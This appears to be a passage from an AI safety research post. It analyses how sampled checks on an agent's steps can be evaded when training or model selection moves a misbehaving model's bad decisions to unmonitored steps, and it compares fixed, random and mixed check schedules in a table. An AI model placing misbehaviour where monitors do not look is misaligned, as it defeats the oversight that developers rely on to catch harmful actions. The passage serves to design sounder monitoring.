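
Concentrating checks on a few steps carries an important risk, because training or selection could move bad decisions to steps that nobody watches. This could happen even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Suppose two candidate models misbehave equally often, but one decides whether to misbehave in the first 10 steps and the other decides later. Checks on the first 10 steps catch the first model in 80% of its bad runs and never catch the second. A developer who picks the model with fewer alarms will pick the second. Training that penalises a model after each alarm could gradually have the same effect.

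Training can change where a decision forms. After Mendi and Bent fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a probe could read the model's decision at the end of the prompt, rather than only after the reasoning. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that training models to refuse partway through a harmful answer "merely pushes the failure point deeper". But neither study trained a model against a monitor, so neither shows that decisions or weaknesses move to avoid checks.

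Checking every tenth step has the same weakness, because bad decisions could move to the other 90 steps. A developer can avoid this by choosing 10 steps at random for each run, which catches 8% of bad decisions wherever they fall. If evidence disappears after one step, no plan with 10 checks can guarantee more. The average step is checked in 10% of runs, so under any plan at least one step is checked no more often than that, and bad decisions could all move to that step.

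A mixed plan keeps most of the benefit of concentration:

| Plan | Caught if 70% of bad decisions are early | Caught if all move evenly past step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 checks on the first 10 steps | 56% | 0% |
| 7 random checks in the first 10 steps, 3 random checks later | 40% | 2.7% |
| 10 random checks over the whole run | 8% | 8% |

The three later checks have only a 2.7% chance of catching a late decision in any one run, but over many runs they can show that decisions have moved to later steps. If a model made such decisions in 100 runs, the checks would have a 93% chance of catching at least one. The developer could then investigate and move more checks to the later steps. Without any checks at those steps, the drop in alarms would look like an improvement in the model's behaviour.

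Checks on irreversible actions are less exposed to this problem. Training may change when an agent decides to delete a database, but the agent still has to issue the delete command, and the check can run at that point.
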